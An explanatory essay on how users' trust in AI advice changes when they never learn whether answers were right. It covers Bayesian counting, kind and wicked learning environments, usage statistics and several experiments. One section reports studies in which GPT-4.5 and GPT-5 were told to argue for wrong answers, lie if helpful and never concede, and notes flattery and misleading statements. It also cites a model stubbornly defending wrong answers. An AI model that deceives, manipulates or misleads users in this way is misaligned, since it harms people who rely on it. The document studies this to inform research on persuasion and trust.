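# How trust in AI changes when users cannot see whether its answers were right

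## How people learn whom to trust, and how the needed information goes missing

People usually decide how much to trust an advisor by taking some advice and seeing how it turns out. For example, they go back to a mechanic whose repairs hold up. This often fails with chatbots, and with many of the computer tools that help doctors or loan officers make decisions, because the user never finds out whether the answer was right. Psychologists and computer scientists have run experiments to see what people base their trust on instead.

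Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot, "Can my landlord evict me for this?" The chatbot answers that he can't without first giving her notice and a chance to fix the problem. She stays, and the landlord grumbles but does nothing more. She will probably count that as a good answer. But the landlord may have let the matter drop because a court case costs money, and no judge or lawyer ever looked at it. If the chatbot had got her state's law wrong, her next few months might have gone the same way. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of real chatbot conversations, uses the tenant's question as its example of the most common kind of legal request, advice on the user's own rights and options. Such requests appeared in 62.5% of the 972 conversations where people sought legal guidance.

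### Trust, reliance and how to measure them

Researchers use "trust" to mean a person's belief about how good an advisor's answers are. They measure it with ratings, or by asking how many of the next ten answers the person expects to be right. Reliance is what the person does with the advice, and they measure it by how often she changes her answer towards the advice, or by how much. Trust and reliance can differ. A tenant may think a chatbot is right only six times in ten and follow it anyway because a lawyer costs too much. A cardiologist may think highly of a diagnostic program and still overrule it on the cases she feels sure of.

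Trust is calibrated when it matches the advisor's real accuracy. If an advisor gets 80% of answers right, expecting 95% is over-trust and expecting 60% is under-trust. *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) takes two parallel terms for reliance from research on automation. Misuse is over-relying on a system that performs poorly, and disuse is under-relying on one that performs well. Even when trust is calibrated, the right amount of reliance also depends on how accurate the person is without help. Someone who gets 90% right alone has little reason to defer to an advisor who gets 80% right, unless she can tell which of her own answers are less reliable.

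Much of the evidence comes from judge-advisor experiments, in which a participant (the judge) answers a question, sees an advisor's answer, and then answers again. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reviews a long line of these studies, nearly all of them with human advisors and with advice in the form of a number or a choice between options. With the first answer, experimenters can tell whether a participant who agrees with the advice followed it or already held that view.

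When the answers are numbers, researchers usually report the weight on advice:

weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant guesses that a flat rents for 1,000 euros a month, sees an AI system's estimate of 1,400, and settles on 1,100. She has moved 100 of the 400 euros between her guess and the system's estimate, so her weight on advice is 0.25. It would be 0 if she had kept her guess and 1 if she had adopted the system's estimate. A weight of 0.25 is too low if she and the system are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, because 0.5 would then work best on average, but it is too high if the system's estimates are close to random. For questions with fixed options, the usual measure is how often participants switch to the advisor's answer after first choosing a different one.

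### Keeping count of outcomes

Outcome feedback is information, given after a decision, about what the correct answer was. In theory, people can learn from it by counting right and wrong answers, and Bayesian statistics has a standard method for doing this.

A Beta distribution can represent a user's belief about a chatbot's accuracy with two numbers, one for right answers and one for wrong ones. A user at Beta(8,2) believes roughly what someone would believe after seeing eight right answers and two wrong ones, and she estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 8 ÷ (8 + 2), or 80%. Even if she hasn't seen any answers yet, the numbers can represent what she has heard from friends or read in the news.

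Now suppose the chatbot is right only half the time on her questions. She asks 20 questions, learns the correct answer to each, and finds that the chatbot got 10 right. She adds 10 to each number to get Beta(18,12), so her estimate falls to 18 ÷ 30, or 60%. She still over-trusts the chatbot, but by 10 percentage points instead of 30. After 100 outcomes, with half the answers right, she would have Beta(58,52) and an estimate of about 53%.

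If she learns none of the outcomes, she has nothing to add to either number. Her estimate stays at 80% whether she reads 20 answers or 2,000, however carefully she reads them.

The user's starting belief also matters, as does how firmly she holds it. If she begins at Beta(80,20), her estimate is the same 80%, but the same 20 outcomes lower it only to 90 ÷ 120, or 75%.

The count is best treated as a standard for what the evidence supports, since nobody does these sums in their head. It also assumes that reading an answer reveals nothing about whether it is correct, which is sometimes false. A reader who knows the subject will catch some mistakes unaided. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which participants adjusted to an advisor's quality without any explicit feedback, for instance when the advisor's guesses were much worse than their own. The tenant went to the chatbot because she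 didn't know the law, so she is badly placed to do the same.

### How the outcomes go missing

Nobody ever tells the tenant the outcome. Lu and Yin point out that developers may also not tell users how well a model performs.

In other cases the outcome comes late. Lu and Yin's examples are college admissions, matchmaking and long-term investment. A woman of thirty who asks a chatbot how to divide her pension savings between shares and bonds will have a fair idea at sixty-five of whether the advice was good. By then the company will have replaced the model many times, so she will be judging one she can no longer consult.

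Selective feedback arrives only after some choices. When a college turns an applicant down, nobody finds out how he would have done there. The missing outcomes can bias people's estimates of a model's accuracy as well as leave them with less evidence. Suppose a model recommends admitting 10 applicants and rejecting 10, and the admissions officer follows it every time. Eight of the 10 admitted students do well. Eight of the 10 rejected applicants would also have done well, so the model was right about only two of them and about 10 of the 20 overall. But the officer sees only the eight successes and two failures among the admitted students. If her initial belief about the model's accuracy was Beta(8,2), it is now Beta(16,4). Her estimate is still 80%, which is 30 points too high, and she is more confident in it than before.

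Aggregate feedback is an overall score that leaves out which answers were right. Suppose a student copies a chatbot's answers to a 20-question practice test and gets back a mark of 10 out of 20 without the corrected paper. The count above uses only totals, so she estimates the chatbot's accuracy at 60%, just as she would with the corrected paper. But the mark doesn't show her where the chatbot is weak. Suppose it got nine of the ten algebra questions right and one of the ten geometry questions. With the corrected paper and a separate count for each subject, she would estimate 85% for algebra (17 ÷ 20) and 45% for geometry (9 ÷ 20). With only the mark, she uses 60% for both, which is too low for algebra and far too high for geometry.

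The hardest gap to notice is confounded feedback, where users see an outcome but other causes contributed to it. Someone asks a chatbot about a sore knee, does the stretches it recommends, and the knee gets better, but sore knees often get better within a few weeks anyway. The education writer David Didau retells a much worse case from medicine. A physician believed he could sense which patients were about to develop typhoid, and he checked his hunches by feeling their tongues. He didn't know to wash his hands between patients, so he infected them himself and counted each new case as a correct prediction.

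### Kind and wicked learning environments

In *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?* (2015), Didau uses a framework from the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who asked when experience produces good intuitions and when it produces confident bad ones. Hogarth's answer is that this depends mostly on the environment and much less on the learner. In Didau's summary, people get accurate and reliable feedback in a kind environment, while in a wicked one the feedback is absent or biased. Hogarth's stock example of a kind environment is weather forecasting, where the meteorologist soon sees whether it rained and her forecast has no effect on the rain. A physician, however, treats the patient based on the diagnosis, and the treatment changes what happens next, so the short-term result doesn't reliably show whether the diagnosis was right.

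In a 2015 article, Hogarth, Tomás Lejarraga and Emre Soyer restated the idea by comparing the setting where a person learns with the setting where she applies what she has learned. The environment is kind when the two match. This definition covers cases that the simpler one misses. The admissions officer, for example, gets accurate feedback on every student she admits, but she learns only from admitted students and applies the lesson to all applicants.

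Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, apply Hogarth's conditions for learning to work with AI advice. They argue that people learn well when feedback is accurate and timely and they can see features of the task that help predict the right answer. Only 10 of the 74 studies they re-analysed gave any participants outcome feedback, so they had little evidence to test this. In three studies with data on each trial, participants learned to side with an AI system that outperformed them, but only when informative signals were available. This result fits the framework, though three studies provide limited evidence.

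Whether a chatbot's user is in a kind or a wicked environment therefore depends on the question. A programmer who asks for a function that sorts a list of dates can run it and see whether it works. If she asks the same chatbot whether a mole on her arm looks dangerous, she is in a wicked environment, because she cannot test the answer that way.

### What people ask chatbots

The companies that run chatbots publish figures on what people ask, but not on whether they later learned if the answer was right, so how often people find out in ordinary use has to be inferred from what they ask.

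*How People Use ChatGPT*, a 2025 working paper by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, economists with access to ChatGPT's usage data, found that practical guidance, information-seeking and writing made up nearly 80% of all conversations. A United Nations University summary of the paper, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, reports that practical guidance accounted for 29% of messages in June 2025, and information-seeking and writing for 24% each. Information-seeking had grown from 14%, and writing had shrunk from 36%. The summary also classifies 49% of messages as asking, 40% as doing (the user wants a piece of work done) and 11% as expressing feelings or views.

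OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), published in August, put the number of users above one billion and found that guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses. Images and other media, at 7.8% of messages, were growing fastest. People were more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing tasks at work as elsewhere, while asking remained the largest category outside work. These figures come from accounts that individuals manage. According to OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, leaving out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding tool, probably understates business and technical use.

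The pattern is similar for Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) sorted conversations by what the user got from them. Explanations were the most common (17%), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Code and other technical work made up about a sixth. In personal conversations, explanations and recommendations together accounted for 47%.

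Programming gives users the quickest outcomes, because wrong code often fails at once, but it made up only 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in June 2025. With writing, users can judge the tone of an email by reading it, but they can't tell from the page whether the facts in a report are true. They may also be less inclined to check. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that users were 3.7 percentage points less likely to check facts in conversations that produced a finished piece of work, such as a document. Guidance and information together made up 53% of messages, and for these, users nearly always have to learn the outcome outside the chat. Sometimes they learn it quickly, as when they cook from a recipe or fix a dripping tap. Tutoring, roughly 10% of all messages, often ends in an exam mark, which is an aggregate score and also depends on the student's own work. The 53% is therefore a rough estimate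 of how often users are left without an outcome. It is too high because it includes requests such as recipes, and too low because it leaves out writing such as reports.

People have the least chance of learning whether an answer was right when they ask about their own lives. In a 2026 study of conversations in which people sought such guidance, Anthropic found that 76% fell into four areas: health and wellness (27%), career (26%), relationships (12%) and personal finance (11%). *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) sorted participants' conversations by the role ChatGPT played, and health (20.8%) and finance (15.7%) were the most common topics when it acted as an advisor. Health outcomes have many causes besides the advice. With career and relationship advice, people usually see only the outcome of the choice they made, so someone who turns down a job doesn't see how it would have gone. Investments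 take years to show results.

People also tend to use AI for more kinds of task over time. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reported that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. That alone doesn't show that they trusted it more, because they may have moved towards tasks whose results they could judge. But someone who has good reason, after months of drafting emails with it, to estimate that it is reliable 80% of the time may assume the same figure when she asks about the dose of a medicine, even though she has never seen whether its answers to such questions were right.

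## A chatbot that was wrong every time

Under the counting method, a user who never learns whether a chatbot's answers were right keeps her initial estimate of its accuracy, however bad the answers are. In November 2026, Jones and colleagues published four experiments that come close to testing this. Some participants talked to a language model that argued for the wrong answer four times in a row, and only some of those participants saw the correct answers afterwards.

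### Five conversations

Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics and probability, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. Jones and colleagues chose questions on which intuition often goes wrong. In one, someone in a canoe in a swimming pool drops a rock from the canoe into the pool, and participants have to say whether the water level goes up or down. It goes down, because a rock in a canoe pushes aside its own weight in water, while a sunken rock pushes aside only its own volume. When 90 students tried the questions beforehand, they got 47% right overall, and only 19% got the canoe question right.

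Each participant then discussed five of the 30 questions by text chat with "an advisor" and answered each one again. In the first three experiments the advisor was GPT-4.5, a since-retired OpenAI model. For each conversation, Jones and colleagues gave the model an answer to argue for and told it to be as persuasive as it could, to build rapport, to lie if that helped, and never to change sides. Participants knew that the study involved some deception, but not what kind, and were warned that the advisor "may not always be correct". Conversations could last up to five minutes, but in the first experiment they averaged a little over one minute and six messages.

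In the first four conversations, which established its track record, the advisor argued for the correct answer every time with some participants, twice with others, and never with the rest. All four conversations were about questions on which the participant had felt very sure. She had answered two correctly and two incorrectly, and the advisor agreed with her twice and disagreed twice. An always-wrong advisor therefore supported her two wrong answers and argued against her two correct ones, while an always-right advisor did the reverse. Because both agreed with her equally often, a participant who didn't see the correct answers would have found it hard to tell them apart.

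The fifth conversation measured reliance. In the first two experiments it was about a question on which the participant had felt unsure, with an average confidence of 21% in the first and 23% in the second. Whatever its record, the advisor now argued against her answer, which meant that it was right for about half the participants and wrong for the rest. Jones and colleagues counted how often people adopted its answer. Since people who are unsure may change their minds anyway, they compared the result with a chance rate:

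chance of switching = (1 − confidence) ÷ 2

Someone who is certain would never switch by chance. Someone with 21% confidence would switch about 40% of the time.

### With and without the correct answers

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the always-right advisor persuaded 95% of the students who talked to it, the half-right advisor 80%, and the always-wrong advisor 61%. The gap between 95% and 61% is too large to be due to chance. The gaps between the half-right advisor and the other two are less certain, because only about 40 students talked to each kind of advisor.

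These students responded roughly as counting right and wrong answers would predict. A user who starts at Beta(8,2), an estimate of 80%, would go to 86% after four right answers, 71% after two right and two wrong, and 57% after four wrong. Persuasion rates are not accuracy estimates, but the order and rough spacing match. The calculation also makes the 61% look more reasonable. On the scale behind the chance formula, 21% confidence amounts to about a 60% chance that one's own answer is right, so a person who still gives the advisor a 57% chance has little reason to prefer either answer. On questions with two options, she could do better by picking the option the advisor rejects, since an advisor who is always wrong is then as useful as one who is always right. There is little sign that people did this, since 61% is well above the 40% expected by chance.

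The second experiment repeated the procedure with 128 students but did not show them the correct answers, and the advisor's record made almost no difference. The always-right advisor persuaded 90%, the half-right advisor 88% and the always-wrong advisor 89%. Jones and colleagues had predicted that the record would still matter, because people in some earlier studies learned an advisor's quality without feedback. This result should be treated with caution on its own, for two reasons. Even the always-wrong advisor persuaded about nine people in ten, so a better record could hardly raise the figure. The two experiments also ran at different times, so something other than feedback might explain the rise from 61% in the first to 89% in the second.

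The third experiment dealt with both problems. Jones and colleagues randomly assigned 420 students either to see the correct answers or not. The fifth conversation was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the advisor always argued for the wrong option. Anyone who followed it gave up a correct answer, and the chance rate was about 3%.

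When people had feedback, the always-right advisor persuaded 67% of them and the always-wrong advisor 21%. Without feedback, the always-right advisor persuaded 38% and the always-wrong advisor 48%, a difference well within chance. By a rough calculation, the 97 people in the two groups without feedback are too few to rule out a true advantage of about ten points for the always-right advisor, but enough to rule out anything like the 46-point gap among people who had feedback.

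Trust can be dangerous even when people have good reason for it. These students had seen the advisor turn out right four times out of four, twice on questions where they had been sure of the opposite answer. Then it argued for something false, and 67% of them abandoned a correct answer. In Hogarth's terms, the setting where they learned about the advisor didn't match the setting where they applied the lesson.

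### One-line hints and human advisors

Good arguments might explain these results, or people might learn that the option the advisor picks is usually right. To separate these explanations, Jones and colleagues gave half the students in the third experiment one line of advice instead of a conversation. It named the answer that "the LLM Assistant" recommended and gave no reasons.

Conversations were much more persuasive than hints (42% against 17% over the whole experiment), but hints showed the same pattern. With feedback, always-right hints persuaded 25% of the time and always-wrong hints 6%. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. The gap with feedback was 19 points for hints and 46 for conversations, but hints started from a lower level, and the statistical test compares odds. An always-right record, compared with an always-wrong one, multiplied the odds of persuasion by roughly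 eight in conversations and roughly five for hints, and the data can't show whether those two effects differ. The record had a somewhat larger effect on how far people's confidence moved in conversations than with hints, though the difference was only just beyond what chance would produce. So people may have learned from feedback mostly how often the advisor's pick was correct. Conversation made the advice more persuasive whatever the record.

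The fourth experiment added human advisors and a newer model, GPT-5. Jones and colleagues recruited American adults online, with an average age of 37. Some of them played the advisor, with the same instruction to argue for an assigned answer, and on 48% of questions they had to argue against the answer they had given themselves. This experiment had no always-wrong advisor, and all 263 people who received advice saw the correct answers.

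A good record made the model much more persuasive. In the fifth conversation, the always-right model persuaded 90% and the half-right model 55%. For human advisors the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

In a survey at the end, people said that the always-right human advisors had seldom been wrong (2.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to the always-right model's 2.4). But when they rated how likely they would be to follow the advisor in real life, a perfect record raised the model's rating from 4.0 to 5.4 and the humans' only from 3.8 to 4.3.

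Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisors couldn't explain even the correct answers well, and this seems the more likely reason. The advisors had no special knowledge of the questions. When they argued for a true answer, they made a false statement in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the model. One of them said that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. A partner who heard a poor argument for an answer and later learned that it was right may have thought the success was luck.

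They also suggest that people give more weight to a machine's past behavior because they expect machines to be consistent. That fits less well with what participants believed. Jones and colleagues had not told them whether the advisor was a person, and 53% of those who talked to a human guessed that it was an AI. If believing the advisor was a machine made its record count for more, the record should have helped many of the human advisors too.

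The table shows the share of people who adopted the advisor's answer in the fifth conversation. Some rows can't be compared with each other because the questions differed. People were unsure of their own answers in the first two experiments and confident in the third and fourth.

| Experiment | Advisor | Correct answers shown | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
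| 2 | GPT-4.5 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
| 3 | GPT-4.5 | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint | Yes | 25% | | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint | No | 19% | | 16% |
| 4 | GPT-5 | Yes | 90% | 55% | |
| 4 | Human | Yes | 51% | 45% | |

### Trust that starts high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these models starts high and that people lose it rather than build it up. They had expected people to be wary of the model at first and to follow it more once it had proved itself. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people who disagreed with it in the first conversation 83% of the time, compared with 50% for human advisors. After four correct answers, its rate was 90%, an increase that could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the always-wrong model's persuasion rate fell from 56% to 35% over the first four conversations as students saw its errors.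 In the second experiment, which gave no feedback, the rate didn't change systematically for any advisor.

The researchers infer this from what people did, since they collected ratings only at the end. The high initial reliance may also be reasonable. Most participants had probably used chatbots before, and someone who has seen chatbots usually get school physics right has reason to follow one on a question about a canoe. The worrying part of the finding is that four wrong answers in a row did not change how much people relied on the chatbot unless someone pointed out the errors.

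Seeing that the model was right does seem to increase people's reliance on it when there is room for an increase. There is little room on questions where people are unsure, because the model persuades nearly everyone from the start. The comparison between 83% and 90% is a poor test of this, because the model argued for a true answer in most of the first conversations and in only half of the last ones. When Jones and colleagues compared conversations in which the assigned answer did not depend on the record, a perfect record raised the model's success from 74% to 90%, although this analysis was exploratory and the evidence for it is modest. In the third experiment, when students were 95% sure of their own answer, the always-right model persuaded 38% of those who hadn't seen the correct answers and 67% of those who had. Part of that difference may have arisen because the feedback also showed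 students that two of their own confident answers had been wrong.

### Doubting the answer without doubting the advisor

People without feedback could often tell that something was wrong. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when the model disagreed with them, it persuaded them 81% of the time when it argued for the true answer and 48% of the time when it argued for the false one. The difference disappeared with one-line hints (25% for true answers, 32% for false ones), which suggests that people were noticing weaknesses in the arguments.

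People's own confidence also affected how easily they were persuaded. Pooling the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that people who were 50% confident were about as easy to move to a false answer as to a true one. At 90% confidence, the true answer had an advantage of about 17 percentage points. Self-rated expertise in physics, logic or probability made no difference to how well people resisted, but people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking resisted a little better.

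A student who rejects a false answer has, in principle, also learned something about the advisor that gave it. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann that shows why. In the model, a source is either reliable and always reports the truth, or unreliable and flips a coin. Suppose a student thinks there is an 80% chance that her advisor is reliable, and the advisor then argues for an answer that she thinks has only a 10% chance of being true.

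- A reliable advisor would argue for that answer only if it were true, so the probability that the advisor is reliable and argues for it is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08.
- An unreliable one would argue for it half the time, which gives 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10.

The chance that the advisor is reliable is now 0.08 ÷ 0.18, or 44%. Her belief in the answer rises from 10% to 50%, and her belief in the advisor falls by almost half. She should carry that doubt into the next conversation, so if the advisor backs one side of a question on which she has no opinion, she should be 72% sure that it is right, instead of 90% as before.

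Collins and colleagues found that people do something like this, though not strongly. Their participants read unexpected claims, such as a nurse saying that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. In one experiment with 131 people, such claims lowered the source's reliability rating by about 1.1 points on a 0 to 10 scale. A replication with 79 people was inconclusive. In another experiment with 416 people, participants rated a later, neutral claim about 0.6 points less convincing when the same source had first said something unexpected rather than something expected.

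In Jones and colleagues' experiments, that carry-over didn't affect behaviour. In the third experiment, students without feedback had four conversations with an advisor that argued either for a true answer every time or for a false one every time. In the fifth conversation, it argued for a false answer to all of them. Of the students who had heard only true answers, 38% followed it, compared with 48% of those who had heard only false ones. Both figures are close to the 48% who had followed false answers earlier on. Students seem to have judged each argument by itself and ignored the advisor's history. Jones and colleagues suggest that people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the advisor was unreliable.

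*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports contrary evidence from a quiz that paid people for correct answers to ten two-choice questions. A persuader, in some cases the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet, steered them towards the right or the wrong option. The paper doesn't mention showing participants the correct answers between questions. People still followed Claude less as the quiz went on, by about one percentage point per question, and nearly all of the decline came when it argued for wrong answers. After someone had stayed at least 80% confident in the correct answer while Claude argued against it, the rate at which people followed Claude dropped from 72.6% to 60.5%. This suggests that they had begun to doubt Claude, though the drop may partly reflect that people who hold firm once are harder to persuade in general.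 That probably isn't the whole explanation, because the same comparison with human persuaders showed no drop (60.0% against 59.1%).

The two studies differ in how much people already knew. Liu and colleagues asked, for example, whether the first person on the moon was Neil Armstrong or Lassie Armstrong. Anyone who knows the answer can be certain when the persuader is wrong. People who took that quiz alone got 70% right. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, people got about half the questions right, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong, so a student who disagreed with the advisor had much less reason to think the advisor was wrong. If this is right, knowledge can partly replace feedback, but only on subjects where people are both confident and correct. Pay may also have helped by giving people a reason to keep track.

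### What people said afterwards

Jones and colleagues' exit ratings show that students did develop some doubt about the advisor. In the second experiment, students without feedback rated the always-right advisor as making fewer errors (3.0 out of 7) than the half-right and always-wrong ones, which they rated the same (4.0 each). Their ratings of how likely they would be to take the advisor's advice in real life didn't differ reliably. In the third experiment, students without feedback rated the always-wrong model as more deceptive and less persuasive than the always-right one, but they didn't report more errors.

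Jones and colleagues suggest that people may have been faintly aware of the errors, but not enough to change what they did. Alternatively, they suggest, people may have looked back at how often they had rejected the advice and rated the advisor accordingly. A seven-point rating can also show smaller differences than a single yes-or-no decision, especially when about 90% of people say yes.

Even with feedback, students' trust in the advisor did not match their reliance on it. In the first experiment, they rated the always-wrong advisor only 2.5 out of 7 as a source of advice in real life, yet 61% had just followed it. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, rating honest error (5.7) and instructions to mislead (5.9) as about equally likely. The reason matters because someone who thinks an advisor is merely careless might keep using it and check the sums, which is little protection against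 an advisor that is trying to mislead.

### How far the results reach

The finding that people don't adjust without feedback comes only from students, about 21 years old, at one American university. The older adults in the fourth experiment learned from feedback as the students did, but all of them received it, so the experiment didn't test whether older adults adjust without it. Jones and colleagues did not pay participants for correct answers in any experiment, and the quiz results suggest that people may be more watchful when they could lose money.

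Five chats in one sitting are also a small part of a regular user's experience. Over months, a user may run into obvious errors, or may get used to following the chatbot. The experiments don't show which effect is stronger. They also don't show how long the persuasion lasts, because Jones and colleagues measured it straight away. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, followed up with people whose views on British policy questions had shifted after talking to an AI system. Five to ten months later, the shift had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9 on a 100-point scale. Beliefs about physics may fade differently, and people may act on bad advice before its effect fades.

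The most artificial feature of these experiments is that Jones and colleagues told the model to win. An ordinary chatbot has no such instruction, is right most of the time, and makes its mistakes by accident. Its mistakes could be harder to spot because there are fewer of them, or easier because it might back down when a user challenges it. In the experiments, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 gave up their assigned position in 8% of the conversations where it was false and in only one of the 1,467 where it was true, so backing down was almost a sure sign that the model had been arguing for a false answer. But users can't count on a chatbot to back down when it is wrong. An MIT Sloan article describes how consultants at Boston Consulting Group tried to check a language model's suggestions on a business case. The more they challenged it, the more strongly it defended its original answer, even when that answer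 was wrong.

Jones and colleagues looked for puzzles that people tend to get wrong and feel unsure about, and nearly any advisor could persuade people who get half of them wrong. Users should catch more errors on subjects they know well. But people often go to a chatbot because they don't know the subject, as the tenant did, and the puzzles may represent their situation fairly well. Jones and colleagues don't expect the results to apply straightforwardly to politics or ethics, where people's views are part of who they are.

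People may find it harder to tell when newer models are misleading them. GPT-5 never gave up its position in 702 conversations. It flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same questions, and made more misleading statements when it argued for something false. Hackenburg and colleagues tested models up to GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 and found them more persuasive than champion debaters. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one).

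Reply length seems to be part of the reason. The models in that study wrote about 294 words per reply, and when Hackenburg and colleagues held a model to about 50 words and a human pace, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Jones and colleagues limited GPT-4.5 to 300 characters, also about 50 words, so a chatbot answering at its usual length might have persuaded even more of their students. Their one experiment with a newer model can't show how people respond when no one confirms its errors, because everyone in it saw the correct answers.

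## Forecasts and estimates made with and without seeing the answer

Jones and colleagues asked people to choose between two options and told their model to always argue for one of them. Other researchers ask for a number, such as a date or a price, and measure how far people shift their answers towards the estimate of an advisor who is trying to get it right. This also lets them work out whether people would have done better by shifting further.

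### Dates of historical events

Early experiments of this kind used human advisors. In *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000), people estimated when historical events took place and then saw someone else's estimate. They gave the advice less weight than their own opinion. They also formed opinions of advisors quickly, and advisors seemed to lose a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

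In the first of these studies, participants saw the correct date after each question and could keep track of who had been closer. Yaniv (2004) ran a similar study in *Receiving Other People's Advice* but never showed participants the correct dates. Thirty undergraduates estimated the years of 15 events from the past 300 years. They then saw each question again, with their own estimate and another student's, and could revise their answer. They earned a small bonus for each final estimate that was more accurate than average.

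In the paper's sample question, about when the Suez Canal opened, the participant has said 1905 and the advisor says 1830. The canal opened in 1869, so averaging the two estimates would bring the participant within two years of the right answer. Yaniv's participants usually moved much less than halfway toward the advice. Their average weight on advice was 0.27, which would move this participant to 1885, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5.

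Yaniv notes that these results resemble those of the earlier study, so seeing the correct answers doesn't seem to have made people much more willing to listen to others. But this compares two separate experiments, and in the later one the advice on each question came from a different advisor, so participants had no single track record to learn.

In Yaniv's third experiment, with 76 participants, people who could not see the answers still gave more weight to advice that pointed towards the true date. A computer made up the advice by adding between 15 and 75 years to each person's first estimate or subtracting them, and half the time this pointed in the right direction. Averaging across the groups Yaniv reports, people gave such advice a weight of about 0.34, compared with 0.28 when it pointed away. Yaniv attributes this to people being able to remember more that supported the better advice.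 For example, someone who guesses 1905 for the canal may vaguely recall that it opened in Queen Victoria's reign, so 1890 sounds more plausible to her than 1920.

People can also recognize bad advice when it is absurd, but only if they know enough about the subject. In the second experiment, Yaniv divided 48 participants by the accuracy of their first estimates. The more accurate half gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own estimate and 0.17 to advice far from it, on average 94 years away. The less accurate half gave weights of 0.44 and 0.49. Yaniv suggests that when advice is far from their own estimate, people who know the subject conclude that the advisor is wrong, while those who know less doubt themselves. The advisors in these experiments gave only a single year. A range would have been a further clue, since an advisor who can only place the canal between 1700 and 1950 is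 plainly guessing.

These clues help people judge one estimate at a time. People can sometimes also learn which advisor is better without feedback. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) found this in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* when advisors' errors were independent of participants' own. Yaniv's two clues depend on knowledge the participant already has, so they are least useful to the people who most need advice.

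### Predicting second dates with an AI system

To test the effect of feedback itself, researchers have to randomly assign who sees the answers. Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues (2024) did this in *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI*, in two experiments with 1,511 people recruited online. Participants predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date. They saw each couple's ages and races, how the two had rated each other on six qualities such as intelligence and fun, and a score for how similar their interests were.

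Participants first went through 12 couples alone, giving each a chance between 0 and 100%. The first two couples were for practice. Participants then saw the same couples again with a machine-learning model's prediction and could revise their answers. The model was right about 79% of the time on couples it hadn't seen before, and its predictions were on average better than the participants' own. Participants earned up to five dollars extra for accuracy.

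Half of the six groups learned after each revised prediction whether the couple had gone on a second date. Ahn and colleagues also varied whether people saw an explanation of the model's prediction. Some saw a bar chart of the factors that most influenced the model's predictions overall (a global explanation), some saw a chart for that particular couple (a local explanation), and some saw only the prediction.

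The table shows, in standard deviations, how much each of these changed the weight people put on advice and the size of their errors. The figures are midpoints of the ranges Ahn and colleagues report. A negative figure for error means people became more accurate.

| | Weight on advice, experiment 1 | Weight on advice, experiment 2 | Error, experiment 1 | Error, experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
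| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 | −0.16 | −0.05 |
| Global explanation | +0.15 | +0.09 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Local explanation | +0.13 | +0.14 | −0.05 | +0.01 |

Feedback increased the weight people gave to the model in both experiments. The effect size of 0.3 is moderate, meaning that the average person with feedback gave the model more weight than roughly 62% of the people without it. Explanations had smaller effects, and only the effect of the global explanation in the first experiment was statistically significant. It was no longer significant when the researchers changed their rule for excluding cases where the person and the model already nearly agreed. Neither kind of explanation made people noticeably more accurate.

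Ahn and colleagues had expected both feedback and explanations to raise trust. They account for the difference by citing earlier research by Hidalgo and others, which found that people judge each other by intentions and machines by outcomes. That finding would also fit Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, in which a perfect record helped GPT-5 much more than it helped human advisors.

Feedback mainly protected people from a bad advisor in Jones and colleagues' experiments, whereas in Ahn and colleagues' study it led people to rely more on a good one, so those without feedback were probably giving the model too little weight. But Ahn and colleagues tested only one model, so their results can't show whether people without feedback would have given a much worse model the same weight. The feedback also showed participants how good their own predictions were, and some may have relied on the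 model more because they learned they were bad at guessing who would want a second date.

### What happened after a bad outcome

Ahn and colleagues also looked at how one couple's result affected the next prediction. Participants who saw outcomes and gave the model a lot of weight for one couple tended to do so again for the next, unless the advice had backfired, meaning that their first prediction was better than the model's and they had moved towards the model anyway. In that case, they gave the model less weight for the next couple. Participants who didn't see outcomes showed no such drop, as one would expect, since they couldn't know that the advice had made their prediction worse.

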